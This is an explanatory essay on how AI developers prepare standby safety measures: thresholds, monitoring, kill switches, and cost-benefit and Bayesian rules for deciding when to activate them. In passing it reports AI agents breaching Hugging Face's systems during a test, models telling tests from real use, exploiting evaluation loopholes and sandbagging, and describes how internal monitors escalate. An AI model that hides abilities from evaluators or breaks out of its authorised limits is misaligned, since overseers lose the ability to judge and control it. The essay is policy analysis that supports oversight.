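# Keeping AI safety measures ready when capability thresholds are uncertain

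## What are standby safety measures, and why prepare them before they are needed?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy. Some of the company's work on Astra did not yet meet the stricter security controls for such a model, so OpenAI paused that work.

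A standby measure is a safeguard or emergency procedure that a developer or government prepares in advance and puts into effect only in response to a particular finding or event, called the trigger. AI developers need standby measures because they do not fully know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, and some of the protections a dangerous model would need take weeks or longer to build. Preparing early takes money and computing power for a danger that may never arrive, but a company that prepares late can be left with a dangerous model and no protections ready.

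### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model's developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. A model also reaches it if someone can give it just a broad aim and it then works out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carries out the whole attack itself. The High level, one step down, covers models that make familiar kinds of attack much easier to carry out at scale. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release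 the model.

Companies publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies that link each threshold to the safeguards it calls for. As Pistillo (2025) describes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, a company first states the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue developing or deploying a model without extra protection. It then promises to add that protection if a model meets those conditions, or to stop if the protection looks insufficient. These promises are called "if-then commitments". The conditions concern what a model can do, which Pistillo calls a proxy for risk. A developer can test a model's abilities in its own laboratory, but the chance of harm also depends on who gets access and what they want.

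Companies vary in how much of this scheme they adopt. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe protections for deployed models, and eleven describe security for the model itself. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit to elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA promise safeguards without defining a capability threshold that would trigger them.

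Even when a threshold is well defined, people have to judge whether a model has crossed it and decide how to respond. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each test it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed the threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results along with whatever else is known about the model and the quality of the tests. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask human experts to study it in more depth. It also recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on them.

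The frameworks are recent. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined later. Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ninth version in under three years. Most of the commitments are voluntary, though the European Union and California have begun to write parts of them into law.

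### Five kinds of measure

Developers prepare five kinds of safety measures, and each depends on things a company cannot improvise on the day it needs them.

The most familiar standby measures limit what users can obtain from a model. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that detect and block harmful exchanges), or opens sensitive functions only to people it has vetted. ASL-3, a set of protections that Anthropic first activated in May 2025, combines classifiers with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. So the company needs classifiers that skilled testers have already tried to break and a vetting process for researchers whose legitimate work looks like misuse, and it needs to know how many false alarms it can tolerate.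 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the new checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including some defensive cybersecurity.

A thief who copies a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, can run it without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, so protection for the weights has to be in place before a dangerous model exists. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic thieves, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. For well-funded attackers, it recommends something close to SL4, the second-highest level on a security scale from the research institute RAND. It plans "moonshot" security research projects for its most demanding threshold, which suggests that some of the protection has not been invented yet.

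Monitoring covers what a model does as it works, including when the company uses it internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's available reasoning and its use of tools. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This works only if the company already has working detectors, spare computing power, people on call and a rule that lets them interrupt an expensive training run.

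A containment plan is a procedure for restricting or shutting down a model that acts outside its authorised limits. The hard part is having a switch that works. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload in which a model produces output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI had a practical reason to build it because, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research run that the company's monitors had flagged in September 2026 failed to stop automatically, and staff had to shut it down by hand.

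OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that even a pause, which consists of not doing something, needs preparation. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, the company stopped a large class of research work and then had to review the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Preparing a pause in advance means listing what is running, giving someone the authority to stop it, and setting conditions for starting again.

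### States of readiness, lead time and upkeep

A safety measure is on paper if it has been described but not built, ready if the developer has built and tested it but not put it into force, and running if it is in force. The distinction matters because a framework can describe a measure in the same words in all three cases.

Some measures have not been written down yet. OpenAI's 2025 framework specifies safeguards for High models, but for Critical models it has only a placeholder, which is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the companies' safety policies, criticized this gap at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI was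 still describing the revision as something it would do. The placeholder is better than no policy because it sets a default, but it relies on a pause to substitute for all the missing measures.

A measure can also be in different states in different parts of a company. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered most dangerous, but it did not monitor all training and other work in which models used tools. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered every internal deployment with tools. OpenAI could truthfully have said throughout that it had monitoring, but an outsider would have learned little from that about whether a given model was monitored.

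Lead time is the time between deciding that a measure is needed and having it in force. The Astra case gives a rough figure. On 28 August, three weeks after its warning, OpenAI restarted the largest training run it had been holding back, once new safety and security requirements were in place. A company starting from nothing would probably need longer, because OpenAI had been hardening its systems since the July incident. OpenAI was also still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September.

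Upkeep is the continuing cost of the staff, computing power, testing and maintenance that keep a measure ready. Few figures have been published. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. The total is unknown because the company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. The estimate is also for a monitor that is running. One that is ready but switched off should use much less computing power, though its owner would still have to reserve capacity for it and keep testing it against attackers who, as Anthropic notes, continually adapt.

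### Three uncertainties

Developers don't know exactly when a model will become dangerous, so they can't schedule work on safety measures like an ordinary engineering project. They face three separate uncertainties, and better information about one does little to settle the others.

Nobody knows precisely at what level a model's capabilities become dangerous. Thresholds rest on threat models, which are reasoned accounts of how someone could use a model to cause a disaster, and most of those disasters have never happened. Their wording is also loose. Pistillo reports the criticism that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant in OpenAI's first framework. Companies also rate people's technical skill differently. Anthropic counts someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree as having a basic technical background, while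 Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, gives a similar education as its example of a medium-skilled actor. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or what protections would then make it safe. A company can therefore perfect a standby measure and still find that it has prepared for the wrong danger.

A second difficulty is telling whether a given model has crossed a threshold. Developers rely on rule-out tests, which are evaluations meant to show that a model is below a threshold. A model that fails such a test is not necessarily above the threshold. Even a pass is not conclusive, because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, and someone may later reveal more with better tools or prompts. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Testing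 has also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Putting a measure into force for this reason, before anyone knows whether a model has crossed the threshold, is called precautionary activation.

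It is also uncertain when a later model will reach a threshold. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. That range is too wide to be much help to a developer planning security work that takes a year. Recent experience has been at the fast end. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and six months later it could not rule out Critical. The final warning was much shorter, as OpenAI based its announcement on tests from "the past few days" and had reached its conclusion the night before.

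### Why waiting for certainty fails

The case for preparing a measure early depends on how its lead time, *L*, compares with the warning time, *W*, which runs from the first credible sign that a model may reach a threshold to the moment it does. If *L* is longer than *W*, a developer that starts work at the first sign leaves a gap of *L* − *W* between the model reaching the threshold and the measure being ready. Waiting for proof, which takes a further time *D*, lengthens the gap to *L* + *D* − *W*. During the gap, the developer can either continue without the protection or stop the work that needs it.

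With Astra, *W* was close to zero because the model already existed when the worrying results came in. *D* was 25 days, ending on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation before tightening its controls, it would have spent those 25 days developing a model of Critical ability under rules it had written for weaker ones. OpenAI avoided this by acting before it was certain, but its lack of preparation still disrupted its research. It says that raising the security of its research environments caused great cost and delays, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new controls.

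There is a serious argument against preparing early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, but acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Companies face the same dilemma. A safeguard designed around a mistaken threat model uses up staff time and computing power, and it may give false comfort.

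Standby measures ease the dilemma by separating the decision to prepare a safeguard from the decision to use it. A company can build and test a safeguard on weak evidence, accepting the upkeep, and wait for stronger evidence before imposing it on users and researchers. When the trigger comes, *L* is only the time it takes to switch the measure on. This works less well for protecting model weights, because that protection is of little use while it is off, and it doesn't work at all for safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

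Developers have partly accepted this reasoning. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches its critical levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Since April 2025, OpenAI has promised to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This rule helps only if the likelihood becomes apparent early enough to finish the safeguards before the model crosses the threshold. In August 2026 it became apparent too late, and OpenAI had to stop work that it would otherwise have continued.

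## How can one decide which measures to keep ready?

Preparing a standby measure and switching it on are separate decisions, and each has a simple rule that compares a known cost with a possible loss. Developers publish few of the figures needed to apply these rules, so the probabilities and dollar amounts in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Paying for readiness

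Suppose that a model crosses a threshold in any given month with probability *h*. A developer starting from nothing needs *Tc* months to put the measure into force (the "cold" lead time), while a developer that has kept it ready needs only *Tw* months (the "warm" lead time). Each month without the measure after the crossing costs *d*. If the crossing happens, readiness saves *d* × (*Tc* − *Tw*). Since the chance of that this month is *h*, keeping the measure ready pays when the monthly upkeep *k* satisfies

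*k* < *h* × *d* × (*Tc* − *Tw*)

If *h* is 5 per cent, *d* is $100 million, *Tc* is six months and *Tw* is half a month, readiness is worth 0.05 × $100 million × 5.5, or $27.5 million a month. If *h* is 1 per cent, the figure falls to $5.5 million. A measure that costs $10 million a month to maintain is therefore worth keeping ready if *h* is 5 per cent, but not if it is 1 per cent.

The meaning of *d* depends on what the developer does while it lacks the measure. If it continues, *d* is the harm it should expect the unprotected model to cause. If it stops, *d* is the value of the work it delays, as when OpenAI paused its work on Astra.

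The rule covers upkeep but leaves out the one-off cost of building the measure. That is reasonable if the developer will have to build it sooner or later, because building early then only brings the bill forward. If the threshold may never be crossed, the developer may be building for nothing, and it has to count that risk too. Let *p* be the chance of a crossing during the measure's useful life and *B* the cost of building it. Building early pays when

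*p* × *d* × (*Tc* − *Tw*) > (1 − *p*) × *B* + expected upkeep

If the measure costs $200 million to build and $5 million a month to maintain, and becomes obsolete after two years, the chance of a crossing in that time is 71 per cent with *h* at 5 per cent. Building early then saves an average of $389 million, while upkeep and potential waste cost an average of $129 million. With *h* at 1 per cent, the chance of a crossing is 21 per cent, the average saving falls to $118 million, and the average cost rises to $264 million, so building early is no longer worthwhile. The developer would still have approved the measure if it had considered only upkeep and ignored the building cost, since $5 million a month is less than the average saving of $5.5 million a month.

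In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) do this calculation with real figures for vaccine factories. Their proposed programme costs $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would create enough capacity to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world's population against a new virus within six months. They put the expected gain at more than $500 billion, compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing. They could start from estimates of how often pandemics happen and how severe they are, but AI developers have no comparable record.

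### Switching a measure on

Once a measure is ready, the relevant probability is the chance *q* that the model has already crossed the threshold. Let *H* be the harm that the measure would prevent each month if it has, and *c* the monthly cost of running the measure. The developer should activate it when

*q* × *H* > *c*

The activation point is therefore *c* divided by *H*. A measure that costs $20 million a month to run and would prevent $1 billion of harm a month has an activation point of 2 per cent.

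This is a long way from requiring proof. A developer that follows the rule would switch the measure on while it was still 97 per cent sure that the model was below the threshold. Precautionary activation can therefore be an ordinary consequence of weighing costs, with no special caution added. The rule also sets a hard standard for rule-out tests. To justify leaving the measure off, the tests have to bring the probability of a crossing below 2 per cent, and results that merely make a crossing unlikely are not enough. (How far a given result can move the probability is a matter of Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)

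*H* includes only the harm that the measure would prevent. If a set of classifiers stops half of the dangerous requests and determined attackers get the rest through, *H* is $500 million and the activation point doubles to 4 per cent. A less effective safeguard therefore needs stronger evidence before it is worth imposing on users.

### What to build first

The two rules suggest starting with the measures that have long lead times, because the lead time multiplies everything else in the readiness rule. With *h* at 5 per cent and *d* at $100 million, a developer can justify spending $87.5 million a month on a measure that would take 18 months to build from scratch, but only $7.5 million a month on one that would take two months. It therefore makes sense to start on hardened data centres years ahead, and to keep a change in the terms of use as a written plan.

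Cheap measures can run all the time. If a monitor costs $1 million a month and would prevent $1 billion of harm, its activation point is a 0.1 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and few developers of advanced models could claim to be more than 99.9 per cent certain that theirs has not. Constant monitoring also works if the tests miss the crossing, which would leave a standby measure switched off.

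Some measures help against several threats, which justifies spending more to keep them ready. Suppose three unrelated thresholds, for biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research, each have a 1 per cent chance of being crossed in a month. In the earlier example, a measure that helps with only one of them justifies $5.5 million of monthly upkeep, while one that helps equally with all three justifies about $16.5 million. A tested way of halting a workload helps with all three, as does protection for model weights, because theft is a problem whichever dangerous ability the model has. A classifier trained to spot questions about pathogens helps only with biology. Planners call the more versatile measures "low-regret" because they will probably have been worth having even if the threat that prompted them never arrives.

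### Safety buffers

The examples so far have assumed that the trigger and the danger are at the same level of ability. A developer can instead leave a safety buffer by setting the trigger below the level it considers dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends buffers to allow for errors in estimating risks and in judging how well safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for them, which is that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

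The buffer has to cover at least the progress that models will make during the lead time, plus an allowance for abilities that testers have missed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which allow a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and never finished the attack. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in two of its ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six of its ten. The best average therefore rose by about 2.2 steps a month. If the first complete attack is the feared event, a safeguard that takes six months to build needed a trigger about 13 steps below 22, at an average of nine, which Opus 4.5 had already passed.

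This draws a straight line through very few models, and the scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. Still, it shows how early a trigger has to be when progress is fast. Anterola and colleagues propose the first reliable sign of a complete attack as a minimum trigger for stronger safeguards across the industry. That could work for switching on safeguards that are ready, but it would be too late to start building those that take a long time to develop.

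A developer can avoid this problem by using two triggers, a low one for starting to build and a higher one for activation. Pistillo suggests basing the low trigger on "precursory capabilities", the component skills that a model acquires on the way to a dangerous ability. The low trigger will produce more false alarms, but these only waste the developer's money, whereas a false alarm at activation restricts the people who use the model. The activation trigger therefore has less room for a generous buffer.

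### Option value

A standby measure resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later without having to. The developer pays for upkeep so that it can act quickly. This flexibility is worth most when the developer is very uncertain now but expects to know more soon. The same argument can favour waiting to prepare a measure, because a developer that has not spent its money can still spend it on a different safeguard.

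Building in stages captures some of both advantages. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer will need the $200 million measure discussed earlier, ignoring upkeep. Having it ready would save $550 million if it is needed, or $110 million on average. Building all of it now has an 80 per cent chance of wasting $200 million, an average loss of $160 million, so the developer would do better to wait. But suppose that $20 million would pay for the slowest parts, such as hiring specialists and ordering equipment, and that a test in three months will show whether the rest is needed. The average waste is then only $16 million. If the early start is enough to finish the measure in time, the developer still saves $110 million on average, for an average net gain of $94 million.

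The result depends on a warning coming before the danger. With Astra there was almost no warning, so an option to finish the work later would have been worth much less.

### What if the probabilities are guesses?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows *h* or *q*. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss why the risks are hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

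Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. For each of several kinds of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. The estimate is proportional to the figure they used for the world's annual losses from cybercrime, which was $500 billion, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are their own judgements. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to estimate the harm.

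Applying the activation rule to their estimate shows roughly how much the uncertainty matters. A safeguard that costs $20 million a month and prevents half of the added harm has an activation point of 3.5 per cent at the low end of the interval and 0.35 per cent at the high end. But a developer that sees a 10 per cent chance that its model is this capable should activate the safeguard in either case.

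It is often easier to work backwards in this way, from the decision to the probability that would justify it. In the first example, a developer that refuses to pay $10 million a month for readiness is acting as if *h* were below 1.8 per cent. It may not know *h*, but it can ask whether anyone on its staff believes *h* is that low. A company that doesn't do this calculation is still accepting some level of risk, and outsiders cannot see what it is. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks and gave each less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company will tolerate.

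A company can adjust its numerical estimates until they give the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues warn that formal risk limits would increase the temptation to produce low estimates and give those estimates "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest, among other remedies, dividing the question between several assessors. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with acquiring materials, so that neither controls the final figure.

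### Extreme losses and useful work

Comparing measures only by expected value can obscure the risk of catastrophe. A measure that reliably prevents $1 billion of harm every month has the same expected value as one that removes a monthly one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, but most people would not regard them as equivalent. Some regulators build an aversion to catastrophe into their limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times less likely than one that kills ten. The permitted yearly probabilities are one in ten million and one in 100,000, respectively.

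A developer could give similar extra weight to the largest losses in *H*, but it would have to choose the weight itself. Existing rules vary too much to offer much guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. A developer could also overcorrect by entering an unlimited loss into the formula. Any probability above zero would then justify any cost, and the formula would no longer help to choose between measures.

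Safeguards also do harm by blocking useful work. Suppose a classifier costs $20 million a month in staff and computing power, and its false alarms cost users another $30 million. The true value of *c* is then $50 million, which raises the activation point from 2 to 5 per cent. In cybersecurity, some of the blocked users are defenders, so a restriction can add to the harm it is meant to prevent.

Anterola and colleagues leave these defensive benefits out of their estimate. They calculate that about 73 per cent of their $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, against which they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defensive AI offset three quarters of that part, the total would fall to about $31 billion. That is still far above the $1 billion they use as a reference point, so the correction would not justify unrestricted public access. It could matter in closer cases, such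 as access for vetted customers, where their result already depends on which figure for global cybercrime they start from.

### The developer pays and others benefit

The rules give the right answer for society only if *d* and *H* include everyone's losses, but a company deciding for itself has reason to count only its own. If it would bear $10 million of the $100 million monthly loss in the first example, the most it would rationally pay for readiness falls from $27.5 million a month to $2.75 million. If it would bear 5 per cent of the $1 billion of harm in the activation example, it would not switch the measure on until the probability of a crossing reached 40 per cent. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an external cost. A company that ignores it will prepare too little and act too late, even if nobody there is careless or dishonest.

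Vaccine makers are in a similar position. Glennerster, Che and colleagues write in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that they often lack sufficient incentives to work fast and expand capacity. Even governments capture only part of the benefit. The University of Chicago's Development Innovation Lab argues that a coordinated global programme would be most efficient, because each country's investment also helps others. It adds that most countries would still gain substantially by investing alone, since they would be first in line for the vaccines.

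Preparing early also benefits an AI developer itself if it has firmly committed to stop work whenever a required safeguard is missing. The developer then loses a month of its own research or revenue for each month it lacks the safeguard. Because it bears part of the loss that would otherwise fall on others, it has a selfish reason to have the safeguard ready. A developer that expects to waive the commitment doesn't have that reason.

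Competition makes the problem worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors already offer. This could allow standards to slip across the industry, because each company can truthfully say that it has added little to the danger.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, since they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Experts broadly agree that companies should not decide alone. In autumn 2024, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average rating (−1.43). The experts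 also leaned against governments alone setting them (−0.42) and preferred panels that include both, along with researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Nearly all agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

Survey participants were also split over whether to base capability thresholds on an unacceptable level of risk, as the rules here try to do. Those outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70), while those in it were neutral (−0.08). Of the experts invited, 44 per cent took part, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey is better evidence about which arrangements experts would accept than about which would work.

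### Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and robust decisions

People who accept all of these problems still disagree about how to decide. Raman and colleagues favor precaution, arguing for "good, not perfect" thresholds and for erring on the side of safety when data are limited. This is most convincing when the harm is irreversible but the measure can be reversed. A developer can switch off a classifier if later tests are reassuring, but it cannot recall stolen weights. Precaution is less helpful for choosing measures on a limited budget, because almost any safeguard can be defended as the safer choice. It also gives no clear answer when a safeguard creates risks of its own, for example by obstructing defenders.

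Cost-benefit analysis makes those trade-offs explicit but relies on the doubtful numbers. Many industries compromise with a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Above one level, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. In a middle band, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If that phrase meant more than three times the benefit, the most a developer should pay for readiness in the first example would rise from $27.5 million to $82.5 million a month. The factor of three is arbitrary, and critics complain that the principle is vague and can stifle innovation, but it does require a company that wants to leave a measure out to justify doing so. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues supported applying it to AI (0.90).

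They were much less sure where the underlying risk limits should come from. Expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received similar, modest support. The average response was exactly zero on whether a company should be strictly forbidden to deploy a model that exceeds a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues take a similar view. They would use risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, but would not base a decision on the estimates alone until the methods improve.

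Robust decision-making tries to avoid relying on probabilities by comparing options across many possible futures and looking for one that does acceptably in all of them. Researchers first developed it for problems such as climate policy, and AI papers such as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) now cite their work. The table applies this method to the $200 million measure. It gives the loss in each future, in millions of dollars, compared with a developer that had known what was coming. The figures assume that finishing the slow parts in advance would halve the delay if the danger came without warning.

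| What happens | Wait | Build everything now | Build the slow parts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model crosses the threshold | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| A model crosses it after a useful warning | 550 | 0 | 0 |
| A model crosses it without warning | 550 | 0 | 275 |
| The danger is one that the measure does not address | 550 | 750 | 570 |

One version of the method is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If the developer considers only the first three futures, that option is to build everything now, which can lose at most $200 million. But if there is a 20 per cent chance of a crossing, and a warning in half of those cases, building the slow parts first is the best option under cost-benefit analysis. It loses about $44 million on average, compared with $110 million for waiting and $160 million for building everything.

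Including the fourth future changes the robust answer. In that future, a developer that builds the wrong safeguard pays for it and is still unprepared for the danger, so building everything now becomes the option with the largest possible loss. The method avoids guessing probabilities but requires a guess about which futures to include in the table. I would not want to base a $200 million decision on that choice alone.

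A developer can rely less on that guess by favouring low-regret measures, which lose less in the fourth row because they are useful against more than one danger. It can also plan to change course. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which draws on environmental governance, recommends policies that adapt as policymakers learn what AI systems can do, and warns them to expect abrupt changes. For a standby measure, that means deciding at the outset which findings would lead the developer to finish building it, switch it on or drop it.

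## How are threat estimates revised as evidence arrives?

A developer that plans to activate a safeguard at a 2 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, as in the earlier example, needs a way to turn test scores, trials and reports of attacks into a probability. In Bayesian updating, the developer starts with a prior, the probability it would assign based on what it already knows. It then estimates how likely the new evidence would be if the model had crossed the threshold and if it had not. The larger the ratio between those two figures, the further the estimate should move.

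### What a low score is worth

Suppose a developer believes, before testing a new model, that there is a 10 per cent chance it has crossed a threshold. It runs a rule-out test on which a model below the threshold scores low 90 per cent of the time. A model above the threshold also scores low 20 per cent of the time, because testers sometimes fail to bring out what it can do. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 100 would have crossed, and 20 of those would score low. Of the 900 that had not crossed, 810 would score low. The probability that a low-scoring model has crossed is therefore

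20 / (20 + 810) = 2.4 per cent

With weaker elicitation, a dangerous model might score low 60 per cent of the time. Then 60 of the 870 low scores would come from dangerous models, so a model with a low score would have a 6.9 per cent probability of being dangerous. Both results are above the 2 per cent activation point, so the developer should switch the safeguard on, or leave it on, even though the model passed its test.

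A single test of this kind could lower the estimate from 10 per cent to below 2 per cent only if it missed fewer than about one in six dangerous models. Developers can't measure that rate directly because they have no large collection of models known to be dangerous. They estimate it mostly by judging how hard and how well the testers tried. A developer that thinks its elicitation was equally likely to have been strong or weak should lower its estimate to 4.7 per cent after a low score.

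High scores are also less conclusive than they look. With strong elicitation, 80 of the 100 dangerous models would score high, but so would 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so a model that scores high has a 47 per cent probability of being dangerous. That is still far above the activation point.

The table repeats the calculation for three different priors.

| Before the test | Low score, strong elicitation | Low score, weak elicitation | High score, strong elicitation |
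|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 6.9% | 47% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 22% | 77% |

The prior matters about as much as the test. A developer that runs last year's test on a much more capable model should start from a higher prior, and the same low score will reassure it less. It should also write down the prior before seeing the score, because otherwise it will be tempted to pick one that puts the revised estimate on the side of 2 per cent it prefers.

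A second test helps a great deal if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Of the 20 dangerous models that the first test missed, an equally good and independent second test would miss only four, and the probability that a model with two low scores is dangerous would be about 0.5 per cent. But if the same weakness in the testers' tools caused both low scores, the second test adds nothing, and further tests with that weakness would add little.

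### Saturation, elicitation and models that recognise tests

Most rule-out tests are automated benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can score. They are fast enough to run on every new model, and until recently they were often enough to show clearly that a model lacked a dangerous capability. METR (2026) explains that companies used to help rule out biological risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. That stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. On biology questions from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent, and the leading models now score far higher.

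A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so well that it no longer separates them. If every dangerous model scores high on a benchmark, and so do 95 per cent of harmless ones, a high score should raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent. A low score would be reassuring, but models rarely get one. AISI cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory, so a model can outscore every expert on a written test and still be below the threshold.

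Weak elicitation, by contrast, leads evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard cybersecurity tests so that it can compare them over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. In its longer simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

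Results also go out of date between versions of the same model. AISI tested one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which became the first model to finish both of AISI's simulated attacks. A low score is therefore evidence about one version of a model with particular tools and a particular budget.

A model that can tell a test from real use might deliberately hide a dangerous ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. In the worked example, sandbagging would raise the 20 per cent chance that a dangerous model scores low, just as weak elicitation does. It is harder to correct, because a bigger token budget would not necessarily lower that chance again. A model that recognises one test may well recognise the next, so repeated low scores would no longer count as independent evidence. Models that exploit loopholes in the scoring can cause the opposite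 error by earning high marks for abilities they lack. Both behaviours make the scores of dangerous and harmless models more similar, so the developer learns less from testing.

Expert red-teaming avoids some of these problems. Specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model by any route they can think of, without a fixed list of questions. One real success shows that the model can provide such help, at least with an expert guiding it. Failure is much weaker evidence because it depends on who tried and for how long. Red-teamers can also find dangers that no benchmark covers, though few companies promise to look for them. Stelling and colleagues scored most of the twelve developers they assessed near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

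### Trials with novices

For biological weapons, many developers worry mainly about "uplift", the extra success a person gains from a model's help. A randomised trial can measure uplift for novices by comparing some who have access to models with others who have only the internet. Benchmarks and expert red-teamers don't measure this. Two of these randomised trials came out in February 2026, and their headline results seem to contradict each other.

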